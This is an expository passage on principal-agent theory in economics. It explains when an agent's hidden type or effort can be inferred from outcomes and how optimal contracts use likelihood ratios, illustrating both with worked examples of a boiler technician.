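# Inferring an agent's type or effort from outcomes in principal-agent models

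## The principal-agent model and the meaning of identification

A principal-agent model describes mathematically how one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has his own interests and knows things the principal does not. Economists use such models for employers and workers, insurers and policyholders, and regulators and the firms they regulate. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) reduces the subject to two ingredients, conflicting objectives and decentralised information, and the problem arises only when both are present. If the agent has different aims but no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls everything he does.

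Laffont and Martimort find an early case in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 about French tenant farmers. The landlord supplied the cattle and took half the harvest. Landlords complained that tenants used the cattle to haul goods whenever they could, since a tenant kept all the profit from haulage but only half the crop. A landlord could not easily tell whether a poor harvest was due to the weather or the tenant.

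Suppose a property manager hires a technician to repair boilers. She is the principal and he is the agent. His *type* is his skill, a fixed characteristic that he knows and she does not. His *effort* is work that is burdensome to him and that she cannot see, such as testing the whole system before he leaves. The *outcome* is whether the repair holds through the winter, which she can observe and base pay on. *Noise* is everything that affects the outcome but that neither of them controls, such as a hidden crack in an old pipe. The *contract* is a rule that sets his pay based on the outcome, such as a fixed fee per visit plus a bonus if the repair holds.

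The order of moves matters. In the version with both a hidden type and hidden effort it runs:

1. Nature, the modeller's name for chance, fixes the technician's type, and he learns it.
2. The manager offers a contract.
3. The technician accepts or walks away.
4. If he accepts, he chooses his effort.
5. Nature adds noise, and the repair holds or fails.
6. The manager sees the outcome and pays what the contract prescribes.

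Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, writes the outcome as x = x(e, ε), where e is effort and ε is noise. Following a suggestion by James Mirrlees, he then drops the noise from the notation. For any given effort, ε produces a probability distribution over outcomes, F(x|e), so the agent can be treated as choosing the distribution directly. For example, a technician who tests the system is choosing a higher probability that the repair holds. This turns a question about hidden behaviour into a question about comparing distributions.

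### Hidden effort and hidden type

Moral hazard is the incentive problem that hidden effort causes, while adverse selection comes from a hidden type that exists before the two sides sign a contract. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) illustrates the difference with an employer and a worker. The problem is moral hazard if the employer knows the worker's ability but not his effort, and adverse selection if only the worker knows his ability from the start. In an intermediate case, neither side knows the worker's ability at first, and the worker discovers it on the job. Rasmusen classifies this as moral hazard with "hidden knowledge" because the two sides were equally informed when they agreed to the contract. He acknowledges that not every economist draws the lines this way.

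Real principals often face both problems at once. The standard example is a regulator who must pay a firm to carry out a public project. A simplified version appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey of Tirole's work on regulation. The firm's cost is

C = β − e,

where β is the firm's intrinsic cost level (its type) and e is the cost reduction that its manager achieves by working. The regulator sees C and neither of the other two. Suppose C comes to 8 million. The firm may have an intrinsic cost of 10 million and a manager who cut 2 million, or an intrinsic cost of 9 million and a manager who cut only 1 million. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, put the general point plainly: a more efficient firm can always match the cost of a less efficient one by working less.

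### Identification

Econometricians, who fit economic models to data, met this difficulty long before anyone wrote down a principal-agent model. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the two dozen or more senses that "identification" has since acquired, Lewbel (2018) credits Wright as apparently the first to recognise the textbook problem of separating supply from demand.

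*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) explains identification with a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations for some good. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and announces the result as the demand equation. Every price and quantity that satisfies both true equations also satisfies the fake one, which has the same form as the original. If he picks his fractions so that the slopes keep plausible signs, no one can detect the fake from market data, however much they collect.

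In the formal definition, θ is the hidden quantity, which for the boiler technician is the pair (type, effort), and P<sub>θ</sub> is the probability distribution of observations that θ produces. θ is *identified* if the map from θ to P<sub>θ</sub> is one-to-one, meaning that different hidden values always produce different distributions. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) reports that statisticians seem to agree on roughly this definition for parametric models. Two values that produce the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*.

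Now put numbers on the boilers. Suppose the manager knows the probability that a repair holds in each of four cases:

| | Diligent | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Less able** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that the technician behaves the same way on every job and that noise strikes each job independently. A long-run success rate of 0.9 then shows both type and effort, since only an able and diligent technician achieves it. So does a rate of 0.3, which only a less able idler produces. But an able idler and a less able but diligent worker both produce a rate of 0.6. The map is therefore not one-to-one, so the pair (type, effort) is not identified in this model.

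Observing more repairs does not help the manager tell an able but idle technician from a less able but diligent one. Any record of n repairs of which k held has probability 0.6<sup>k</sup> × 0.4<sup>n−k</sup> in both cases. A manager who initially thought the first case twice as likely as the second will therefore still think so after a thousand repairs.

An ordinary shortage of data is a different problem, which more observations can solve. After ten jobs the manager may well confuse a 0.6 technician with a 0.9 one, since a 0.6 technician succeeds in eight or more out of ten about 17% of the time. After a hundred jobs, a cutoff of 77 successes would lead her to misjudge either of them less than once in a thousand. Koopmans separated the two problems by supposing that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and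 asking what would still be unknown.

A hidden quantity is *partially identified* when the data narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. Lewbel calls the set of values observationally equivalent to the true one the *identified set*. For a technician with a success rate of 0.6, that set has two members, able but idle and less able but diligent. The manager can rule out the other two cases, so she knows that he is either able or diligent, but not both. Koopmans gives a similar example, a demand equation in which the data determine the relative importance of this year's and last year's income but not the effect of price.

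The manager can tell the two cases apart if she also has a log of hours on site, and hours depend on diligence but not on skill, because the two cases would then produce different combinations of hours and successes. She can also raise the bonus until an idle technician would choose to be diligent. The able technician's success rate then rises to 0.9, while the less able one's stays at 0.6 because he was already diligent.

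Both remedies depend on an assumption that cannot be tested against the success record. An able technician may work short hours because of speed rather than idleness. Koopmans's remedy for the prankster also depends on an outside assumption. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not belong in the demand equation, then any fake demand equation with some supply mixed into it must contain rainfall, which reveals that it is fake. But the investigator has to assume that rainfall does not belong in the demand equation, and if rainfall does not affect supply either, this test cannot detect the fake. Lewbel similarly argues that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

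### Who is inferring what

"Can effort be inferred from outcomes?" runs together three questions, and the answers can differ within the same example.

The principal faces one inference problem after seeing the outcome. For example, a manager may want to know how likely it is that the technician was idle, given that a repair failed. If she starts out thinking all four cases equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that she should now put about 44% on less able and idle, 25% on each of the tied cases (able and idle, less able and diligent), and 6% on able and diligent. She can't calculate these probabilities without her starting ones. In Laffont and Tirole's two-period model, the regulator likewise revises his beliefs about the firm's efficiency after seeing its first-period cost, then writes a new contract.

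In the pure moral hazard model, the principal has no need to infer effort from the outcome because, as Holmström points out, the principal already knows which effort the contract will induce. The best contract still bases pay on the likelihood ratio, as if the principal were weighing the outcome as evidence about effort.

The contract designer asks earlier, and hypothetically, whether the distribution of outcomes would change if the agent departed from the desired effort. If it would not, no pay based on outcomes can reward the right choice over the wrong one. (With many possible actions, the requirement that the distribution change becomes a condition called full rank.) In the boiler example, diligence raises the success probability by 0.3 for both types of technician, from 0.6 to 0.9 for the able and from 0.3 to 0.6 for the less able. Suppose diligence costs either type the equivalent of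 £30 a job, and both care only about average pay net of that cost. Then diligence is worthwhile whenever 0.3 × bonus exceeds £30, so any bonus above £100 makes both types work diligently, and the manager does not need to learn which type she hired.

With a bonus of £120 in place, she knows that every technician is diligent, so a success rate of 0.6 must mean that the technician is less able. She can now tell the two explanations apart, even though the record of repairs is unchanged, because she deduces effort from the contract and infers only ability from the outcomes.

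The remaining question is whether an outside analyst can recover technicians' skills, efforts and costs from the contracts and results of thousands of property managers. Unlike the manager, she does not have the table of success probabilities, so she can infer little even from a success rate of 0.9 until she has some reason to believe that able and diligent technicians achieve it. But she sees many different contracts, and the differences between them may help her. This setting is the closest to the one Koopmans had in mind, and claims that effort is "not identified" are usually about it. Such a claim can be true of the analyst's data even when the manager's bonus works as intended.

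### What the standard model takes as known

The manager's deduction about the £120 bonus worked because she knew a great deal already. In Holmström's formulation the agent's utility is u(s(x)) − c(e), where s(x) is his pay when the outcome is x and c(e) is his cost of effort, and the principal keeps x − s(x). The standard model then assumes:

- The principal knows the agent's preferences, including his attitude to risk and what he could get elsewhere.
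- She knows what each level of effort costs him.
- She knows the distribution of outcomes that each action produces, and the agent agrees with her about it.
- If there is a hidden type, she knows which types are possible and how common each one is, though not which one she has hired.
- The agent picks whatever action gives him the highest expected utility under the contract.
- The principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a court enforces it.

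Laffont and Martimort warn that the contract depends on the court, even though the court seems to have nothing to do because nobody ever pays a penalty in equilibrium.

For inference, though, the first three items matter most. With the bonus still at £120, diligence might cost some technicians £30 and others £60, without the manager knowing which are which. Diligence raises a technician's expected bonus by £36, so only those with the £30 cost choose to be diligent. The manager then again cannot tell whether a success rate of 0.6 comes from a less able technician who was diligent or an able one who found diligence too costly.

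The obvious source of this knowledge is the agent, whose interests may differ from the principal's. Holmström ran into this problem in his first job, as a 23-year-old planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had hired him to run a model with thousands of variables that would help top management divide up investment funds. When he visited the factories to collect data, people there wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their own plans funded. After some months he recommended dropping the project.

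## What one outcome says about effort

Suppose the property manager knows everything the standard model assumes and also knows that her technician is able, so only his effort is hidden from her. If he succeeds 90% of the time when diligent and 60% of the time when idle, a failure is four times as likely when he idles (0.4 against 0.1), while a success is only one and a half times as likely when he is diligent.

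The £120 bonus worked for a technician who cared only about average pay. The manager can tie such a technician's pay to the outcome as closely as she likes, because he doesn't mind if it varies and she can adjust the fixed fee to compensate. Holmström points out that she could even rent him the business, so that he kept all the proceeds and paid her a fixed sum. Most people do mind if their pay varies. A technician whose pay depends on the state of old pipes wants extra for bearing that risk, so the manager should vary his pay only as much as it takes to keep him diligent.

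### The best contract with two levels of effort

Let the agent choose between high effort, H, and low effort, L, which cost him c<sub>H</sub> and c<sub>L</sub> in utility, with c<sub>H</sub> the larger. The outcome x has density f<sub>H</sub>(x) under high effort and f<sub>L</sub>(x) under low effort. If the principal is content with low effort, a flat wage will do. If she wants high effort, she looks for the pay schedule s(x) with the lowest expected cost that meets two constraints:

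- The agent accepts: ∫u(s(x))f<sub>H</sub>(x)dx − c<sub>H</sub> ≥ U, where U is the utility he could get elsewhere.
- He prefers high effort: ∫u(s(x))f<sub>H</sub>(x)dx − c<sub>H</sub> ≥ ∫u(s(x))f<sub>L</sub>(x)dx − c<sub>L</sub>.

Let λ be the amount the principal would save if the first constraint were slightly looser, and μ the same for the second. Now raise pay by one pound at a single outcome x. This costs her f<sub>H</sub>(x) on average. It gives the agent extra utility u′(s(x)) whenever x occurs, which loosens the first constraint by u′(s(x))f<sub>H</sub>(x) and the second by u′(s(x))[f<sub>H</sub>(x) − f<sub>L</sub>(x)]. At the best contract the cost equals the saving:

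f<sub>H</sub>(x) = λu′(s(x))f<sub>H</sub>(x) + μu′(s(x))[f<sub>H</sub>(x) − f<sub>L</sub>(x)].

Dividing through by u′(s(x))f<sub>H</sub>(x) gives the formula at the centre of the theory:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f<sub>L</sub>(x)/f<sub>H</sub>(x)].

The left side rises with pay because a risk-averse person values an extra pound less when he already has more. On the right, λ sets the general level of pay and μ sets how strongly pay responds to the outcome. The fraction f<sub>L</sub>/f<sub>H</sub> is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. When an outcome is equally likely under both efforts, the bracket is zero and the agent gets the flat wage set by λ alone. He gets more when the outcome is more likely under high effort and less when it is more likely under low effort, and the adjustment grows with the strength of the evidence.

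Suppose a boiler technician's utility from s pounds is 2√s, so that 1/u′ is √s. Diligence lowers his utility by 3 units, and he could get 20 units elsewhere. A manager who could see his effort would pay a flat £132.25 for diligence, which gives him 23 units of utility. When she can't see it, the bracket is 1/3 for a repair that holds and −3 for one that fails. The two constraints then give λ = 11.5 and μ = 1.5, so √s is 12 after a success and 7 after a failure, and she pays him £144 if the repair holds and £49 if it fails.

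Her average bill is £134.50, which is £2.25 more than she would pay if she could observe effort. Relative to the flat wage, the technician gains £11.75 when the repair holds and loses £83.25 when it fails. The loss is larger mostly because a failure is much stronger evidence about effort than a success.

### Why pay follows evidence the manager does not need

The manager knows this contract makes the technician diligent, so she can only attribute a breakdown in January to bad luck, but she still docks his pay.

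In a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the paper that gave the formula much of its present interpretation, Holmström conceded that reading the contract as statistical inference is "not quite accurate". He kept the reading because he thought it matched how people reason in practice, and he still found it surprising in his 2016 lecture.

Hart and Holmstrom, in *The Theory of Contracts* (1987), made the resemblance exact. Let γ be the probability that an observer gives to high effort beforehand, and γ<sub>x</sub> the probability after she sees x and applies Bayes' rule. The formula then becomes

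1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ(γ<sub>x</sub> − γ)/[γ<sub>x</sub>(1 − γ)].

If an observer is initially 50% confident that he was diligent, a failed repair lowers that to 20%, and (0.2 − 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5) is −3, the same number as before. If the observer starts at 90%, confidence drops to about 69%, and the expression is again −3 because the starting belief cancels out. The manager is certain of his diligence, and the formula gives the same answer for any amount of doubt, so pay can't be a record of what she believes.

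The likelihood ratio appears instead because the manager, who fixes the deduction before the technician chooses his effort, wants it to hurt an idle technician more than a diligent one. A deduction after a failure hits a diligent technician one time in ten and an idle one four times in ten, so it is a good deterrent for the risk it imposes. A deduction tied to something equally likely either way, such as the day of the week, would add risk without deterring idleness. The same ratio measures both how strongly an outcome points to idleness and how well a penalty on that outcome discriminates between idle and diligent technicians.

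The manager can only predict the technician's effort, and a small error in her assumptions can make the prediction wrong. Under the best contract, he is indifferent between diligence, which gives him 23 − 3 = 20 units, and idling, which gives him 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14 = 20. The model assumes that he then chooses diligence. If diligence costs him 3.1 units instead of 3, he idles, and she goes on believing that he is diligent until a long run of repairs shows a success rate near 0.6. She can also expect him to idle when he is in fact diligent, if she left out motives such as career concerns, the wish to impress future employers.

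The contract also requires the manager to keep a promise she will later regret. Stole (1993) notes in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that once the agent has acted, the risk he still bears serves no purpose. Suppose the technician has finished the job but winter has not begun, and the manager offers him a flat £133 in place of the contract. He would accept, because he slightly prefers £133 for certain to the gamble, and she would save £1.50 on average. But if he expects that offer, he has no reason to be diligent. The penalty for failure therefore motivates him only if she will impose it even when she believes he was diligent.

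### Rare, harsh punishments

A repair that holds or fails gives weak evidence at best. Suppose instead that the manager scores each boiler's performance, and that the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 if the technician idles and on 1 if he is diligent. The likelihood ratio is then

f<sub>H</sub>(x)/f<sub>L</sub>(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2).

A score of 0.5 is no evidence either way. A score of −1 is about 4.5 times as likely under low effort as under high effort, and a score of −3 is about 33 times as likely. This ratio grows without limit as the score falls, so a low enough score can be arbitrarily strong evidence of low effort.

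No pay schedule can then satisfy the formula for the best contract. As x falls, f<sub>L</sub>/f<sub>H</sub> grows without bound and the right side eventually turns negative, whereas 1/u′ is always positive. Mirrlees (1999) explained the problem in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper that had circulated since 1975. Contracts based on outcomes can come as close as one likes to the *first best*, the result the principal would get if she could see effort, so for any contract there is a slightly better one.

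In these crude contracts, the manager pays a flat wage unless the score falls below some cutoff, and then imposes a severe penalty. For each cutoff, the penalty has to be just large enough to make diligence worthwhile. The last two columns below give utility in multiples of the utility the technician loses by being diligent.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty if diligent | Chance if idle | Penalty needed | Average loss to a diligent worker |
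|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 16% | 7 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.13% | 760 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 | 0.009 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty has to grow enormously, but a diligent worker becomes so unlikely to suffer it that his average loss shrinks towards zero. The manager therefore needs to add less and less to the worker's wage to compensate for the risk.

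Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires that the agent's utility can fall without limit, which rules out the boiler technician above, whose pay and utility can't fall below zero. The principal must also know the far tail of the distribution, where she has almost no data. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, a diligent worker's chance of falling below −3 rises from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 2,300. His average loss at that cutoff rises from 0.024 to 0.33, so he would refuse a contract that had looked nearly free of risk.

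The shape of the tail matters even more than its width. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, point out that when noise follows a fat-tailed Student-t distribution, very good and very bad results carry little information about effort. If diligence again shifts the centre from 0 to 1, but the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, the most extreme member of that family, a score of −3 is only 1.7 times as likely under low effort as under high effort, and a score of −30 only 1.07 times. The worst scores are nearly worthless as evidence about effort because they are almost entirely due to bad luck. Müller (1997), in *The Mirrlees-Problem Revisited*, extended Mirrlees's result to other distributions for which low output reliably indicates shirking, including the lognormal, the gamma and the Weibull. He also includes the t-distribution, presumably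 with effort doing something other than shifting its centre.

The scheme also depends on the agent choosing his effort once and for all. Hart and Holmstrom imagine a worker who is paid at the end of the week and can watch his output accumulate. With a cutoff in place he waits to see whether he needs to work at all. A contract that pays the same amount for every extra unit avoids this, since his reward for the next unit never depends on how the week has gone, and Holmström and Paul Milgrom built their explanation of linear pay on that idea. (An agent who could choose any output distribution he liked would restrict the principal further still.)

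If scores are normally distributed, no score, however low, proves that the technician idled, but under some other distributions a score can. Suppose the score equals effort plus noise that is uniform between 0 and 1, with effort 0 for idling and 0.5 for diligence. Idle scores then lie between 0 and 1, and diligent scores between 0.5 and 1.5. A score of 0.3 proves idleness because a diligent technician cannot produce it. A score of 0.7 is equally likely under either effort level, so it is no evidence of effort. An idle technician scores below 0.5 half the time, so penalizing those scores by a little over twice the cost of diligence is enough to deter idling. A diligent technician never pays the penalty, so the principal reaches the first best exactly.

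Mirrlees's tail punishments approximate this case, with near-certainty in place of proof. The proof needs no starting beliefs and no assumptions about what the technician wants, but the boundary must be exactly where the manager thinks it is. If a diligent technician can occasionally score 0.49, she will punish him for that score, certain that he shirked. Holmström's 1979 paper mostly sets aside cases where an outcome can prove low effort, by assuming that effort changes how likely the outcomes are but not which ones are possible.

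### Higher output as evidence of lower effort

Among these examples, a higher score can be evidence of lower effort only in the Cauchy case, where a bad score can count against the worker more than a very bad one. The same thing can happen with distributions that don't have fat tails.

Suppose a salesman's market is equally likely to be in a slump or a boom. His sales, measured against some baseline, are normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that depends on the market and his effort. If he idles, the mean is 0 in a slump and 10 in a boom. If he works hard, it is 1 in a slump and 11 in a boom. Hard work adds one unit to mean sales in either market. It also makes sales more likely to exceed any given threshold, a relation economists call *first-order stochastic dominance*.

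Sales of 2 are about 4.5 times likelier under high effort than under low effort. They almost certainly came from a slump, where they are one unit above the high-effort centre and two above the low-effort centre. Sales of 9 almost certainly came from a boom, where they are one unit below the low-effort centre and two below the high-effort centre, so they are about 4.5 times likelier under low effort. The best contract therefore pays the agent more for selling 2 than for selling 9. Overall, sales below 0.5 are evidence of low effort, sales between 0.5 and 5.5 of high effort, sales between 5.5 and 10.5 of low effort, and sales above 10.5 of high effort.

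Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a starker example. Profit equals effort plus luck, where effort lies between 0 and 0.9 and luck is either 0 or 1, so every profit figure reveals effort exactly. A profit of 1.0 requires no effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 requires effort of 0.1 and bad luck, so it can make sense to pay the agent less for the larger profit. Stole gives an example with three outcomes. The lowest, middle and highest outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. The middle outcome is the strongest evidence of low effort, so the principal should pay least for it.

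The *monotone likelihood ratio property* rules out all of this. It holds when f<sub>H</sub>(x)/f<sub>L</sub>(x) never falls as x rises. With more than two levels of effort, the same must be true of every pair of levels. The normal, exponential and Poisson distributions all have the property when effort sets the mean. Pay in the best contract always rises with the likelihood ratio, so under this property pay never falls as output rises.

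Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it gives any observer who is not already certain about effort a more optimistic view of it, in the sense of stochastic dominance. He shows that higher output is always more favourable than lower output if and only if the monotone likelihood ratio property holds strictly. Inferring hard work from a good result therefore depends on an assumption about noise. The inference fails for the salesman, even though his effort is extremely useful to his employer.

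If a contract pays more for 2 sales than for 9, a salesman with 9 sales could lose or postpone seven of them to earn more. Hart and Holmström observe that if an agent can freely dispose of output, only contracts whose pay never falls as output rises are workable, whatever the likelihood ratio. They also see a deeper weakness in the model. Because output matters only as evidence of effort, its physical size puts almost no restriction on pay, and nearly any pay schedule is optimal for some distribution of outcomes. Holmström concludes that the basic model can't explain why piece rates are so common, since the very different trades that use them are unlikely to share a likelihood ratio.

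### Which other signals belong in the contract

The model does much better at predicting what pay should depend on. Suppose the manager can observe something else, y, besides the outcome x. The same derivation goes through with the joint density of x and y, so y belongs in the contract exactly when it changes the likelihood ratio. It fails to do so when the joint density splits into two factors:

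f(x, y|e) = g(x|e)h(y|x).

Effort appears only in the first factor. Once you know x, the distribution of y is the same whatever the agent did, so x is a *sufficient statistic* for effort. Under the *informativeness principle*, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979, an additional signal can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about effort that x does not.

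Holmström's proof shows why even a very noisy signal is worth using. As a bonus tied to y gets smaller, the cost of the added risk shrinks with the square of the bonus, while the benefit from stronger incentives shrinks only in proportion to it. If the bonus is small enough, the benefit exceeds the cost. Even casual supervision is therefore worth something if it costs nothing to carry out. The principle doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, so the manager can't use it to decide whether to buy one.

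In insurance, the principle can rule out the size of a loss as a signal of effort. Suppose good locks cut a household's yearly chance of a burglary from 3% to 1% but don't affect how much burglars take once inside. A theft of any size is then three times as likely without the locks, so its size is no further evidence of whether the household used them. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge the same deductible for every claim and cover the rest in full. But if careful driving makes crashes milder as well as rarer, the size of the loss is evidence about care, and the driver should generally pay more after a bad crash than after a scrape.

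The 1979 paper also has an example close to the boilers. A repairman's effort determines how long some components of a machine will last, while another component, outside his control, can fail at any time. If nobody can tell which part broke, his pay depends only on how long the machine ran. If an inspection can identify the part, he should earn more when it was the one outside his control. His pay should still depend on the running time in that case, because if the machine ran for ten months before the other part broke, his own work lasted at least ten months.

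### Relative performance pay

A signal that an agent's effort doesn't affect can still help reveal that effort if it carries information about his luck. Suppose two technicians work through the same winter. Each one's score is his effort (0 or 1) plus noise with variance 1, and four fifths of that variance comes from weather that affects both equally. The manager has given the second technician a contract that leads him to choose effort 1. The first technician scores −1.

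On its own, the first technician's score of −1 is about 4.5 times more likely under low effort. If the second technician scored 1, a normal result for a diligent worker, the weather was probably ordinary, and the evidence against the first technician rises to about 65 to 1. If the second also scored −1, the weather was probably terrible. The first technician's score is then about 1.3 times more likely if he was diligent, so he deserves a small bonus, even though his score alone looked like grounds for a penalty.

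Relative performance pay is useful because comparing agents' results helps separate each agent's effort from the noise they share. This argument doesn't depend on rivalry motivating them. Hart and Holmstrom stress that the comparison is useless at best when agents' results have no common source of noise. When the noise is normally distributed, a weighted average of colleagues' results contains all the information the comparison can provide. Rank alone usually contains less, so a prize for coming first wastes information, although rank can be easier to measure.

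Executive pay seems an obvious application because a firm's profits depend heavily on the state of its industry. Hart and Holmstrom report that Rick Antle and Abbie Smith found in 1986 that executives' pay did depend on performance relative to other firms, but less than the theory predicts. This may be because executives can shed industry risk through their own investments, but Hart and Holmstrom prefer the explanation that filtering out luck distorts decisions. If an oil company removes every effect of the oil price from its chief executive's pay, she has no reason to consider the oil price when she decides where to drill. Paying colleagues by comparison can also discourage them from helping one another, or encourage them to agree not to work too hard. The basic model leaves out such effects because its agent chooses only how hard to work.

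### Large deviations and worthless signals

When the agent has only two levels of effort to choose from, the principal only has to make sure he doesn't prefer the other one. When effort can vary continuously, economists usually assume that if the agent can't gain by working slightly more or slightly less, he can't gain by any other change. They call this the *first-order approach*, because it replaces the full incentive constraint with a first-order condition from calculus. The original proof of the informativeness principle relies on it, but Mirrlees showed in the same 1975 paper that it can give the wrong answer.

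In an example from Azevedo and Wolff, the owner of a small company hires a manager who has $50,000 of her own and whose pay can't go below zero. Output is normally distributed around her effort, with a standard deviation of $20,000. When the manager's alternatives are poor, the owner's best contract aims for effort of $177,200 and pays nothing unless output exceeds $113,100. She gains nothing by working slightly less than the target, but she is just as well off giving up almost entirely, and checking only small changes in effort misses this. Once she has a guaranteed alternative worth about $600, the owner has to offer a more generous contract, which makes working hard clearly better than giving up. Azevedo and Wolff prove more generally that checking small changes is enough when the agent's alternatives are good enough, and the monotone likelihood ratio property is the most substantial of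 their conditions.

The failure matters for the choice of signals. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) describes a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. A log of his office hours would show whether he shirked. But if the far-fetched project tempts him more than shirking does, he would come in every day to work on it. The log is then useless to the firm, even though it is informative about effort in the usual sense, while an audit of his spending would be valuable.

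Chaigneau and colleagues show that a signal can be useless to the principal even if it helps distinguish the desired action from every alternative. In their example, the agent has two ways of shirking, both costless. Compared with honest work, a good result with signal 1 is half as likely under the first way and equally likely under the second. With signal 0, the pattern is reversed. If the principal pays more after signal 1 and less after signal 0, she makes the first way of shirking less attractive but the second more attractive by the same amount, so she does best to ignore the signal.

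That example depends on an exact balance, and almost any small change to the probabilities or costs restores the signal's value. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exceptions form a set of measure zero, so the probability of one arising in randomly chosen circumstances is zero. Their stronger version of the principle is therefore safe for most purposes, but a signal must meet much stricter conditions than in the 1979 version, and a principal can't check those conditions without knowing every temptation her agent faces.

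Limits on punishment create a more ordinary exception. Chaigneau and colleagues note that informative signals may have no value when the agent's pay can't fall below some floor. If the technician already gets nothing for a failed repair, proof that he caused the failure can't reduce his pay further.

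## Which changes of effort leave a trace in outcomes

Real agents usually have more than two options, and a contract has to make the desired one better for the agent than all the others. Economists represent these options as a matrix with one row for each action and one column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome under that action, so every row adds up to 1. If two actions have identical rows, no contract based on outcomes can reward one more than the other, and nobody can tell from the outcomes which one the agent took.

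Suppose the boiler technician can skip the tests, test part of the heating system, or test all of it. Most of the work in either test is draining the system first, so a full test takes only a little more effort than a partial one.

| | Repair fails | Repair holds | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No test** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Part test** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Full test** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

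The costs are in units of utility, and so are the bonuses below, which means that the argument works for any attitude to risk.

### An action that no bonus can buy

The manager wants the part test, perhaps because a full test leaves the tenants without heating for too long. She can vary only the bonus b for a repair that holds. The technician prefers the part test to no test if 0.3b is at least 3, so b must be at least 10. He prefers it to the full test if 0.3b is at most 1, so b must be no more than 3.33. No bonus meets both conditions, so she cannot get him to choose the part test. As she raises the bonus from zero, he skips the tests until it reaches 6.67 and then switches to the full test.

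Suppose he tosses a coin before each job and does a full test on heads and no test on tails. His repairs hold half the time, as they do with the part test, so any contract pays him the same on average. But the coin toss takes only 2 units of effort on average and the part test takes 3, so he would prefer the coin toss under any contract.

Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, gave the general condition. An action is implementable if and only if no mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower expected cost. In symbols, write π(y|e) for the probability of outcome y under action e, and c(e) for its cost. Then e fails to be implementable exactly when there are weights λ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 on the other actions e<sub>i</sub> such that

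Σλ<sub>i</sub>π(y|e<sub>i</sub>) = π(y|e) for every y, and Σλ<sub>i</sub>c(e<sub>i</sub>) < c(e).

An action is ruled out if the agent can imitate its outcomes with less effort. That is easy to see, but it is surprising that nothing else can rule an action out, as Sekiguchi (2001) remarks in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*. The proof uses Fan's 1956 theorem on systems of linear inequalities. A contract gives the agent some utility v(y) after each outcome y, and it must satisfy one inequality for each alternative action. A suitable contract exists unless some sum of the inequalities, multiplied by non-negative weights, is a contradiction. For the part test, the inequalities are 0.3b ≥ 3 and −0.3b ≥ −1, which add up to 0 ≥ 2. The weights that produce the contradiction, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities in the agent's coin toss.

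Suppose the technician can now do the part test without draining the system, so that it costs him only 1. Any bonus between 3.33 and 10 then makes the part test his best choice. With a bonus of 5, he nets 1.5 units from the part test, 1 from no test and 0 from the full test. The coin toss still gives the same outcome probabilities as the part test, but it costs 2, so it is now worse for him. The probabilities haven't changed, so whether a principal can induce an action depends on costs as well as on evidence.

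In either case, the manager can't distinguish the coin toss from the part test from the record alone, however many repairs it includes. But if his success rate is 0.5 and she knows that the part test costs him 3, she can deduce that he is tossing a coin (or something like it). If she knows that it costs him 1, she can deduce that he is doing part tests. As with the £120 bonus earlier, the deduction depends on what she knows about his costs.

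A principal often needn't worry much about actions she can't induce, because she wouldn't want them. Sekiguchi considers a principal who cares only about the outcome and what she pays. He proves that her first-best action is implementable if it would still be first-best with a risk-neutral agent. Exceptions require an agent who strongly dislikes risk. Suppose a repair that holds is worth £100 to the manager, and the technician's utility from pay is its cube root. He would earn nothing elsewhere. If she could see his effort, she would pay him nothing for no test, £27 for a part test and £64 for a full test. Her average profit would be £20, £23 and £16 respectively, so she would choose the part test, which is the only one of the three she cannot induce by paying for outcomes.

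Hermalin and Katz were mainly interested in a principal who can see what the agent did but can't prove it in court. In the earlier example with two effort levels, the best contract paid £144 if the repair held and £49 if it failed. Renegotiation spoiled that contract because a manager who hadn't seen the technician's effort would offer him the same flat sum whatever he had done. If she watched him work, she can offer him £132.25 if he was diligent and £100 if he idled. Each offer is worth exactly as much to him as the contract it replaces, so his incentives don't change, and she pays only what she would have paid if a court could see his effort. As Sekiguchi explains, the same method works for any implementable action. The outcomes a court can verify may be very noisy, but the manager's own observation helps only if those outcomes make the action implementable.

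### Adding a third outcome

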